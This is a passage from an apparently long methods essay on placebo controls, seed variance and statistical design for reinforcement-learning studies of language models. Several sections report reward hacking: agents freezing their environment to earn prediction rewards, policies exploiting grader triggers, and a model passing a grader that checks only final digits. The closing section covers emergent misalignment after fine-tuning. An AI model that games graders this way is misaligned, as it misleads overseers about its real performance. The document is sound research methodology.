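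- **As an auxiliary loss.** The actual next observation supplies the correct prediction, and the optimiser directly raises the probability of that text, as in ordinary supervised training. This happens alongside the usual GRPO update and never touches the rewards or advantages.

Rewarding the agents for predicting the next observation made them much worse at their tasks. Qwen3-4B succeeded in about half of its tasks without this extra reward, but two runs with it ended at 1.0% and 0%. The agents learned to keep anything new from happening, which is the easiest way to make the next observation predictable. One collapsed 1.7B agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for one that had not collapsed, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time.

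### Why a small weight gave no protection

Suppose every rollout in a group fails. Let C be the task reward they all share and sᵢ the sum of the prediction differences in rollout i. The total reward is Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ, so the group's mean is C + λs̄ and its standard deviation is λσₛ. The advantage is therefore

$$A_i = \frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

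The weight λ cancels. If four failing rollouts earn prediction bonuses of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, the same as if only the first had completed the task.

The cancellation is exact only if nothing else distinguishes the rollouts. These runs also penalised invalid actions by 0.1, and the software normalised over every step in a group, up to 200 values, instead of over four totals. The result was much the same in practice. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, advantages in failed groups reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, and all three runs collapsed.

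Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation prevented the collapse, and the agent finished at 51.6%, slightly above the ordinary baseline's 49.5%. But the matched control, which had the same change to the formula and no prediction reward, reached 52.6%, so there is no sign that rewarding predictions helped.

Another arm kept the division but replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4% but never settled at zero. Noise that the policy can't control can evidently reduce success a lot by itself, but complete collapse seems to require a signal that the policy can learn to exploit. Each of these comparisons used one run per arm.

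### A ladder of placebo targets

The auxiliary loss looked much more successful. To find out why, Yu Wang trained Qwen3-4B on a series of targets, each closer to the true ones than the last. The *training score* below is the average of the last six checks during training, each on 32 games. The *final score* is the last checkpoint's score on 140 test games. All scores are percentages, listed in the same seed order.

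| Arm | Extra training | Training score, by seed | Final score, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 49.5, 39.1, 51.6 | 42.9, 40.7, 48.6 |
| Extra compute | Second pass over the rollouts, no target text | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| Random tokens | Random words without the prediction format | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| Random vocabulary | Words unrelated to the environment, in the prediction format | 73.4, 77.6, 60.9 | 87.1 |
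| Shuffled targets | Correct predictions attached to the wrong steps | 76.0, 60.4, 48.9 | 81.4, 67.9 |
| True targets | Correct predictions | 69.3, 63.5, 50.0 | 68.6, 57.9, 52.1 |

Training on the true targets raised the average final score by about 15 points over the baseline. The placebos cast doubt on whether learning to predict the environment caused that gain, which the baseline comparison alone could not test. For the first seed, random words did as well as true predictions on the final test, and both kinds of formatted nonsense did better. For the second seed, shuffled targets also beat true ones, by 10 points. Extra compute had little effect, so the most likely cause of the gain is training on some additional text.

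The exact ranking is much less certain. Training scores with shuffled targets differed from those with true targets by +6.7, −3.1 and −1.1 points. The average difference is 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +14 based on three pairs, so true predictions could have a sizeable advantage. Even the 14.2-point gain from true targets over the baseline has an interval that includes zero. The evidence that some auxiliary text helps is stronger because it comes from all the arms. Eight of the ten runs with target text scored higher than the best of the three baselines.

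The gain also failed to replicate cleanly elsewhere. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the baseline's final score was 60.0%, while two runs with true targets scored 63.0% and 46.0%. With Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, two of three runs with true targets collapsed to zero and the third finished at 85.0%. A single run with shuffled targets did not collapse and scored 79.3%. The study suggests that true content might be riskier than shuffled content at this size, but even if shuffled targets also caused collapse two times out of three, a single run would avoid it a third of the time.

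Registering the predictions in advance makes the study more credible, particularly because it reports the failed ones, such as a forecast that the largest model would collapse last. But the study has few runs, all from one author, one agent framework and one model family, at a quarter of the usual training budget. The results are a good reason to require placebo targets in other studies that credit an agent's improvement to a better model of its environment, but they can't establish that such content is generally useless.

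### When shuffling does hurt

In other agent experiments, it mattered which step received which signal. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that combines feedback on the whole episode with feedback on each action, using a score to weight the two at each step. Shuffling those scores among the steps of an episode lowered the success rate in ALFWorld from 96.9% to 88.5%.

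Some of that 8.3-point drop may be harm from the misplaced scores. Schulz included no-reward copies to check for this kind of harm, and the arms with a constant mixture serve the same purpose here. They trailed the full method by only about 4 points, which is a better estimate of how much correct placement added.

Shuffling can also test a mechanism without measuring success. The method in *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses the environment's response to an action to decide which tokens deserve credit. The most-credited token received 38% of the credit on average with the correct response, 21% with a response from another episode, and 17% with no response. The method was evidently using the content of the feedback, but the result comes from one seed and doesn't show whether the agent performed better.

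### Corrupting a known share of the rewards

A *graded control* removes a known share of the information in a reward instead of all of it, so that the experimenter can plot performance against the amount of corruption. Let r* be the correct reward, 0 or 1, and r̃ the reward that training uses. If the grader accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ₊ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ₋, independently of anything else about the response, then

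$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,r^*$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ρ₊. The factor in brackets, usually called J, is the share of the difference between right and wrong answers that remains in the reward. If a fifth of all rewards flip, J is 0.6. If half of them flip, J is zero and the reward is a coin toss, so the scale runs from the random-reward arm at J = 0 to ground truth at J = 1.

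Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and inverted all the rewards in a group with a set probability. They used three to six seeds per setting and scored models by the share of unit tests passed. The model scored 48.7% before training and 89.0% after training with clean rewards. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than a point on average, and inverting 30% lowered it by two points. The drop was much larger at 40% and above. The intervals include larger losses, such as 2.9 points at 20% corruption, and the test had only 90 problems.

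How the errors cluster also matters. At 10% corruption, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 89.1%, compared with 86.4% for flipping individual rollouts, though the 86.4% figure rests on two seeds. One likely reason is that individual flips can reward some wrong answers over others. In a group of eight wrong answers, there is a 57% chance that at least one reward flips. If exactly one does, that wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65. Inverting the whole group leaves the rewards tied, so every advantage is zero.

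An experiment that varies the share of flipped rewards should include 50%, where the reward carries no information about correctness. Without that point, a flat curve could mean either that training tolerates errors in the reward or that the reward's information never mattered. One study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, the model didn't learn, so the gain in that setup depended on information about correctness. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so tolerance measured on one model may not carry over to another.

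The 50% corruption arm also has to be a real placebo, with no useful signal left in its reward. Plesner and colleagues kept a penalty for missing code blocks at every level of corruption, so their 50% arm still rewarded the right format.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random flips don't closely resemble the mistakes of most real graders. A *random error* depends only on whether the answer is right. A *systematic error* depends on some other feature of the response, such as a keyword, and the policy may learn to produce that feature. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongly accepted answers that the policy can learn to reproduce can stop progress or reverse it. In one case, a model trained against a language-model judge learned to answer "Thought Process:" 94% of the time.

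Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, created such errors deliberately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, with a grader that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their responses with it, but their working stayed mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with clean training. When the word was "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Shao and colleagues had rewarded the same word when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its score rose because that model reasons well in code.

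To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage a perfect grader would give to responses containing the trigger. Training tends to collapse if the trigger is common at the start and this average is negative, while progress tends to stall at a middling level if the average is positive.

The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final result. One grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number. Accepting only answers on one side of that number halved the accepted range but made the final result worse, probably because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently. A grader that rejected every answer in English began with an error rate near 100% on correct answers, but it only delayed learning. Qwen started answering in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused the language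 detector to misclassify its answers.

An experimenter could test whether the pattern of a grader's errors matters by counting its false acceptances at each step and reassigning them at random among the wrong answers. This placebo keeps the error rate but removes the pattern that the policy could exploit. If training with the real grader does more harm than training with the placebo, the pattern is responsible for the difference.

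Such an experiment needs an independent measure of correctness, because the training logs can't provide one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The policy receives only the grader's verdicts, so its prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. A monitor that uses only this record therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

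They also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence, using a grader that checked only the last two. Over five seeds, GRPO raised the acceptance rate to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of answers were fully correct. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of answers were correct. Although the setup made cheating unusually easy, the result shows that reward can rise while most answers remain wrong. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and the wrong beginning, and earlier fine-tuning had included answers that copied it.

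### A reward model in place of the checker

A grader may also be informative without checking answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same 5,000 mathematics problems. One run used a rule-based checker, and the other used a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences. It scored each response without seeing the correct answer.

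| Test | Untrained (%) | Gain with checker (points) | Gain with reward model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Minerva | 35.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

The reward model recovered most of the gain on three of the four tests. It also brought the MATH-500 score to 79.2% when the training prompts were ordinary chat requests. Yin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a strong reward model may recognise correct reasoning. But if neither the type of reward nor the subject of the prompts makes much difference, elicitation could explain much of the shared gain.

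A placebo arm would help to separate these explanations. The experiment sampled one response per prompt, so the reward model's scores would have to be shuffled across prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. If training on the shuffled scores also produced a 7-point gain on MATH-500, the reward model's judgement would not be needed to explain the gain.

### What a shuffled arm can show that a random arm cannot

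Shuffling a text signal breaks only its link to each step, whereas replacing it with random words can also change its format and vocabulary. If the real signal outperforms random words, any of these differences could be the reason.

In the first seed of the ALFWorld experiment, true predictions beat random tokens by 7.8 points in training score, but shuffled predictions beat the true ones by 6.7 points. Accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the lead over random tokens, though it could have seemed to without the shuffled control.

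Shuffling is a weaker control when a signal takes only a few values. For example, a prediction that some object will be visible may be true at most steps, so it can remain true after shuffling moves it to another step. The random-vocabulary arm covers this case because its targets contain no information about the environment.

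## Deciding how many training runs to make and reading the result

Changing the random seed can affect the result of a training run more than changing the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithful reasoning, then measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. The accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Although every run differed significantly from its own controls, a researcher who trained only once with each reward could have concluded that either reward was better, depending on the seeds.

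### What differs between two runs

*Training-seed variance* is the variation in final scores between runs that differ only in their seed. What the seed controls depends on the software. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find items on a computer screen, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the run used, their order, and the random draws used to generate the rollouts. All runs started from byte-identical weights. In other studies, the seed also sets the starting values of newly added weights, so a paper should state what its seed changes.

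Scores also vary between repeated tests of the same weights (evaluation noise) and between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Neither is a substitute for measuring the variance between training seeds. Neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training history, so their scores can be close even if another seed would have ended ten points lower.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates these sources for agents in a simulated grid world, using a standard statistical model. With questions in place of its maps, the variance of an arm's average score over n_s seeds, n_q questions and n_r responses per question is

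$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{question}}}{n_s n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{n_s n_q n_r}$$

The third term covers questions that suit one trained model better than another. Sampling more responses shrinks only the last term.

Sampling more responses per question can still reduce the number of training runs needed when evaluation noise is large. Suppose the seed-to-seed standard deviation is 1 point and a test with one response per question adds noise of 2 points. The average of four runs then has a standard error of √(5/4), or 1.1 points. With 16 responses per question, the noise falls to 0.5 points and the standard error to 0.56. Reaching that precision with one response per question would take 16 runs.

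### How many runs an effect needs

Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and n the number of runs in each of two arms. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. For a true difference δ to be detectable, it has to exceed its standard error by a factor of z_α + z_β, where z_α sets the risk of a false alarm and z_β the chance of missing a real effect. Solving for n gives

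$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level has z_α = 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% *power*) has z_β = 0.84. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula with a standard deviation of 5 points, the figure from his own runs. The first row below shows his results, and the other rows use the same formula with smaller standard deviations.

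| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per arm for a 5-point effect | For a 3-point effect | For a 2-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The number of runs needed quadruples when the effect is half as large and falls to a quarter when the standard deviation is halved, so reducing the variation can take less compute than adding runs. Verma reports that training in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third of its 16-bit value, and so cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. Both arms would have to use the 4-bit format, though, and the claim would then be about 4-bit training.

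The smallest run counts in the table are too low. The formula treats σ as known, but an experimenter has to estimate it from the same few runs, and a single run gives no estimate. With a t-test, which accounts for this, the comparison listed at four runs per arm needs six.

### The standard deviation has to come from the same setup

Several 2026 papers measured much smaller deviations than Verma's, each using three seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, which trains models to write code, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. *QLPO* reports 0.4 to 0.7 points for accuracy averaged over five benchmarks. WinDOM's three scores were within 0.9 points of each other on every test.

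*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, August 2026) reports a much larger deviation. The study used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train a Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs of one configuration, each with a different seed, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated the sampling error of their 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and the training variation at roughly twice that. The 7.7-point range between runs was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the recipe, and it undermined five conclusions they had already written down.

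The gap between these studies comes partly from what they measured. An average over many benchmarks smooths out changes that affect only one of them. In the Greek study, the low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so formatting failures may explain much of its lower score. The length of the model's reasoning hardly differed between seeds. QLPO's method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between seeds, but it shortened responses by 27%, which is more than three standard errors. Three runs per arm were enough to show the change in length, but it would take many more to show whether accuracy changed.

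An experimenter therefore has to measure σ for the model, reward, training length and test being used. The value of σ may also differ between arms. Random rewards push the weights in arbitrary directions, so their runs may well end further apart than runs with a consistent reward. If so, the formula should use σ_T² + σ_P², the sum of the treatment and placebo variances, instead of 2σ².

If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to six times an estimate from three runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a range of 2.3 to 27.7 points for theirs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, compared results from 3 and 20 seeds. Three seeds didn't settle the ranking of the methods, and small numbers of seeds could understate the variance. On most of its tasks, however, using more than five seeds narrowed the intervals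 only slightly.

### Pairing runs by seed

An experimenter can use the same list of seeds in both arms and analyse the difference between the two runs that share each seed. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, comparing a new training method with the existing method DAPO on scores averaged over 14 benchmarks.

| Seed | DAPO (%) | New method (%) | Difference (points) |
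|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64 | 87.88 | 3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18 | 87.88 | 3.70 |
| 44 | 84.79 | 87.29 | 2.50 |

The average difference is 3.15 points and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.61. Dividing that standard deviation by √3 gives a standard error of 0.35, so the gain is 9.0 standard errors from zero. With only three pairs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96. Xiao and colleagues report an interval from 1.64 to 4.65 points (p = 0.012).

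Pairing made this result less precise. Treating the six runs as independent gives a narrower interval, about 2.4 to 3.9 points. Pairing helps only if a seed that does well in one arm also tends to do well in the other, and here the opposite happened, presumably by chance. There is little reason to expect a strong correlation, because two runs with the same seed see the same prompts in the same order but produce different rollouts once their weights diverge. Sharing seeds takes no extra work and removes differences in the data, but the experimenter should choose between the paired and unpaired analyses before seeing the scores.

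The p-value of 0.012 also assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which three values are too few to confirm. A *sign-flip test* avoids this assumption. It tries every combination of plus and minus signs on the differences and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed average. Three pairs have only eight combinations, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/8. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that even with five pairs the minimum is 1/32, or 0.031.

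With three unpaired runs per arm, the strongest possible result is that every treated run beats every control run, as happened in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues. The probability of this by chance is one in 20. Three runs per arm can therefore support a claim about a large effect, of roughly three standard deviations (3σ) or more. That is 1.5 points if σ is 0.5, and 15 points if σ is 5.

### When the runs split into two groups

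An average with an error bar is misleading when some runs succeed and others fail. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the eight random-reward runs on one OLMo-2 checkpoint averaged about 40%, but none finished near that score. The Greek study may be a milder case, with two runs near 76% and one near 69%.

Small experiments can easily miss such a split. If a third of all runs fail, three runs will include no failure 30% of the time, and the method will look reliable, with a small standard deviation. An experimenter needs eight runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 29 if only a tenth of runs fail.

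A paper should plot every run's final score as a separate point. If the scores form two groups, it should report the share of runs that succeed, using a definition of success fixed in advance, and the typical score in each group. Comparing success rates between arms takes many runs. With eight runs per arm, four successes in one arm and none in the other give a two-sided p-value of 0.08 with Fisher's exact test, while five and none give 0.03.

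### The best run and the best checkpoint

Reporting the best of several runs inflates the score even if nobody has done anything else wrong. For normally distributed scores, the best of n runs lies above the true average by this many standard deviations:

| Runs | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best run | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.77 |

With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of eight runs will be about 7 points too high. Picking the best run in each arm cancels this bias only if both arms have the same number of runs and the same spread. If two arms have equal averages but standard deviations of 1 and 5 points, their best runs out of eight will differ by almost 6 points. A placebo with erratic results can therefore look as good as the treatment.

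Choosing the best checkpoint within each run adds to the problem. In the earlier example of ten equally good checkpoints with 2 points of noise each, the highest score was about 3 points too high. If the seed-to-seed standard deviation is also 2 points, the highest score across eight such runs will be more than 6 points too high.

Choosing the checkpoint before training and reporting the average over all runs avoids selecting for good results. The simplest choice is the final checkpoint, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated in *MLToolBench*, a study of agents that build machine learning models. Averaging a few checkpoints near the end, at steps chosen in advance, also works. Dropping collapsed runs also selects for good results, so those runs should stay in the average unless the hardware failed.

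### Why the comparison is with the placebo

Write T for the average score with the treatment, P for the placebo's average and S for the starting score. The gain that papers usually report is

$$T - S = (T - P) + (P - S)$$

P − S is the change that the procedure produces without the information under test. This change can come from format, side effects of the optimiser, memorised answers or a poor starting prompt. Only T − P measures the effect of the information, so a claim about what the model learned from the reward has to be based on T − P.

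Zhang trained a small Qwen model to write Python in two arms, one with a reward based on about three tests per task and the other on about a hundred. Wrong programs often passed the smaller set. Both arms improved over the untrained model by between 2.3 and 2.9 points on held-out tasks from the same collection. If Zhang had trained only the arm with the larger set, the gain might have looked like a benefit of stricter tests. Over all the held-out tasks, the stricter arm finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

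An improvement can also require information in the reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their fine-tuned Greek model with verifiable rewards in one arm and random rewards in another. The share of answers that lacked the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% with verifiable rewards and stayed flat with random ones.

Estimating T − P takes more runs than estimating T − S, because the placebo's average varies with its training seeds and the untrained model has no training seeds. Researchers sometimes avoid the extra runs by testing each arm against the starting score and noting that only the treatment's gain is significant. That doesn't show that the treatment beat the placebo. If the treatment gained 5 points and the placebo 3, each with a standard error of 2, only the treatment's gain is significant. But the difference between the two gains is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which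 is not significant.

### A worked design

*All standard deviations and scores in this example are invented.* A team wants to claim that rewarding correct answers improves a model's performance on new math problems more than the same training without feedback on correctness. It considers a difference below 3 points too small to matter. It chooses model A, which often solves problems by writing code, and model B, which comes from a different family and never does. The test has 600 problems published after both models were released, and the team samples 16 responses to each problem.

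The team has a budget of 60 training runs of 300 steps each, divided equally between the models. In a pilot with three ground-truth and three random-reward runs per model, the standard deviations are about 1.2 and 2.0 points. The team uses the pilot to check the software, estimate these deviations and choose the learning rate, but not to decide whether the effect exists.

| Arm | Pilot runs per model | Main runs per model | Purpose |
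|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 3 | 8 | The treatment |
| Random, by fair coin | 3 | 10 | Training without feedback on correctness |
| Format-only | 0 | 6 | The effect of rewarding boxed answers |
| Prompt-only | 0 | 0 | The best score without training |

When two arms are compared using a fixed number of runs, the result is most precise if each arm's share of the runs is proportional to its standard deviation. The ground-truth arm is compared with both the random and format-only arms, so it should get about √2 times as many runs as its standard deviation alone would suggest. Assuming that the format-only runs vary as much as the ground-truth ones, the 24 runs should be split between the ground-truth, random and format-only arms in the ratio 1.7 to 2.0 to 1.2, which gives them 8, 10 and 6 runs. The prompt-only arm uses the best of 20 prompts, chosen on separate development questions, and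 the prompts for the trained arms are chosen the same way.

With these numbers, the main comparison has a standard error of √(1.2²/8 + 2.0²/10), or 0.76 points, and about a 96% chance of detecting a 3-point effect in each model. If the pilot underestimated both standard deviations by a quarter, the chance of detection would still be about 80%. The team decides that this margin is worth the extra runs because the pilot's estimates are rough.

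The team then registers its plan publicly before starting the main runs. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a study of biological world models, froze its code, registered it with the protocol, and only then created the seeds for the main experiment. It kept the pilot out of the final analysis. *Memory or a Clock?* fixed 30 seeds, including three named pilot seeds, in a plan file before any run started. The first approach is safer if the pilot influences any later decision, as it does here.

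Zhang also fixed a margin of 1.5 points before any pilot and labelled each result as confirmatory or exploratory. Fixing the margin in advance made a null result informative, because the interval ruled out a benefit of 1.5 points or more from the stricter tests. The published record includes two failed checks of the labelling procedure. After the second, Zhang required a calculation before any further check, showing that a sound procedure would have at least an 80% chance of passing.

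The team's plan contains these decisions:

1. The main result is ground truth minus random reward, separately for each model, with an unpaired 95% interval. The claim succeeds only if both intervals lie above zero. Because both must succeed, the two tests need no correction for multiple testing.
2. If an interval includes zero and its upper end is below 3 points, the team will report that any benefit is too small to matter. If the upper end is higher, it will call the result undecided.
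3. Each run's score is the average over steps 260, 280 and 300. Collapsed runs count. The team restarts a run only after a hardware failure, and with the same seed.
4. Comparisons with the format-only, prompt-only and untrained scores are secondary. Anything else is exploratory.
5. The team logs the share of prompts that produce an update, and saves checkpoints for a later comparison at equal distance from the starting weights, because a fair coin may cause more training than the real reward.

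Here are the invented results:

| Arm | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 41.0 | 34.0 |
| Prompt-only | 49.0 | 35.0 |
| Format-only | 50.8 | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.5 | 32.5 |
| Ground truth | 57.0 | 38.0 |

Ground-truth training raised model A's score by 16 points from its starting value and model B's by only 4, but on both models it scored 5.5 points higher than the random-reward arm. If the standard deviations in the main runs are close to those in the pilot, the interval for that difference runs from about 4 to 7 points on each model, so the claim holds.

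The team should account for the other arms when wording the result. On model A, a better prompt alone produced half of the 16-point gain, and random rewards added little beyond that. On model B, random rewards lowered the score by 1.5 points, so part of the 5.5-point difference may reflect that drop. Comparing against the format-only arm gives a more cautious estimate of 2.5 points for that model. The team can say that feedback on correctness helped both models, but it shouldn't attribute all of the 16-point gain to the reward.

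### What each pattern of results supports

In this table, "above" means the interval for the difference excludes zero, and "level" means the interval is narrow enough to rule out a difference that matters.

| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Ground truth is above every placebo and the prompt-only arm in both families | Feedback on correctness improved both models beyond what format, the training procedure or a better prompt achieved |
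| Ground truth is above random but level with format-only | Rewarding the format is enough to explain the gain |
| Ground truth and random are level, and both are above the untrained model | The procedure raises the score, and the gain doesn't depend on feedback about correctness |
| Ground truth is above random, and random is below the untrained model | The two rewards have different effects, but part of the gap may be harm from the placebo |
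| Ground truth is above the placebos but level with prompt-only | The model used the feedback, but a prompt achieves the same score without training |
| Ground truth is above random in one family only | The claim holds for that family; the other may lack the ability or need different settings |
| No arm improves, including ground truth | The setup can't test the claim |
| The interval includes both zero and the smallest difference that matters | Nothing yet; the experiment needs more runs or less noise |
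| One arm's runs split into successes and failures | A claim about how often training succeeds, if there are enough runs to compare the shares |

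## Controls for the claim that training caused misbehaviour

A higher rate of misbehaviour after training needs the same scrutiny as a higher test score. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, is now usually called *emergent misalignment*. Later studies also reported it after reinforcement learning.

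A model that misbehaves after training on bad behaviour may have learned something general from it, but there are other possible explanations. Further training can weaken the safety training that teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which even harmless instruction data had this effect, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that the choice of harmless examples matters. Training may also change the format of a model's answers in a way that affects a judge's ratings, or make the model less coherent, so that a judge mistakes garbled text for malice. Finally, a few unusual training runs may account for the whole result.

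### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This method has no reward to replace, so they changed the examples in their control arms instead.

| Arm | Training examples | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | The assistant supplies code with security holes and doesn't mention them | The treatment |
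| Secure code | The assistant supplies sound code | Fine-tuning on any code causes misalignment |
| Educational | The assistant supplies insecure code, but the user has asked for it for a security course | Insecure code causes misalignment whatever the reason for writing it |
| Jailbroken | The assistant complies with harmful requests | The model has merely stopped refusing |

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor the educational examples produced the broad misalignment. The jailbroken models behaved differently from the insecure-code models, which counts against explaining the misalignment as a simple loss of refusals.

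The educational arm is an unusually tight control because the code stays nearly the same and only the apparent intent changes. But two later studies cast doubt on what it shows. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both datasets and sampled 400 answers per arm to the eight questions. The untrained model gave no misaligned answers. The rate of misaligned answers was 1.8% to 5.2% in the insecure-code arms and 4.5% to 8.0% in the educational arms, so on this smaller model the control produced at least as much misalignment as the treatment.

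*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data did show significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The educational framing may therefore have tied the misbehaviour to a cue instead of preventing it.

In the same study, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations. Averaged over three training seeds, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on a standard test, but 25.0% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. Experimenters should therefore test every arm both with and without the cues in its training data.

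### Control data that disrupts the model equally

Secure code and correct advice are close to what a chat model would have written without the training, so training on them probably changes the weights less than training on the same number of bad examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gradients when a model was trained on safe financial advice than on risky advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose as the model fitted its training data more closely. A secure-code control can therefore rule out the number of examples as the cause of misbehaviour, but not the size of the weight change.

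A better control for the erosion of safety training uses data that is harmless but strange. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on odd scatological themes. They counted 5.88% of coherent answers as misaligned after the first kind of training and 4.52% after the second. Rates from different models and judges aren't directly comparable, but a study that reports 5% misalignment after training on bad advice should show that odd, harmless data produces less on the same model.

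Nadaf also ran a control much like a shuffled reward, though only for the first training step, and measured how closely the first weight update pointed towards preferring misaligned answers on unrelated questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, insecure code scored 0.019 and ordinary harmless chat scored 0.023. Insecure code whose link to the prompts had been destroyed scored highest, at 0.032, while a random direction scored almost zero. So at the first step, nearly any real text pushes the model slightly towards misaligned answers. Intent still had an effect. On the same code, the insecure framing pushed harder than the educational one for 69% of the question groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared.

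Differences in the length of training answers can also mislead. Rao and colleagues made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned even after further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the recovered model misaligned again. The original misalignment effect has stronger support than the rapid recovery. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, reproduced it with new datasets and calls it robust.

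### What the judge counts as misaligned

Most of these studies use another language model to classify answers as misaligned. Betley and colleagues used a judge model to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Gupta and colleagues rescored a fixed set of answers with different judge models, different ways of combining scores, and different rules for answers exactly on the threshold. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on these choices.

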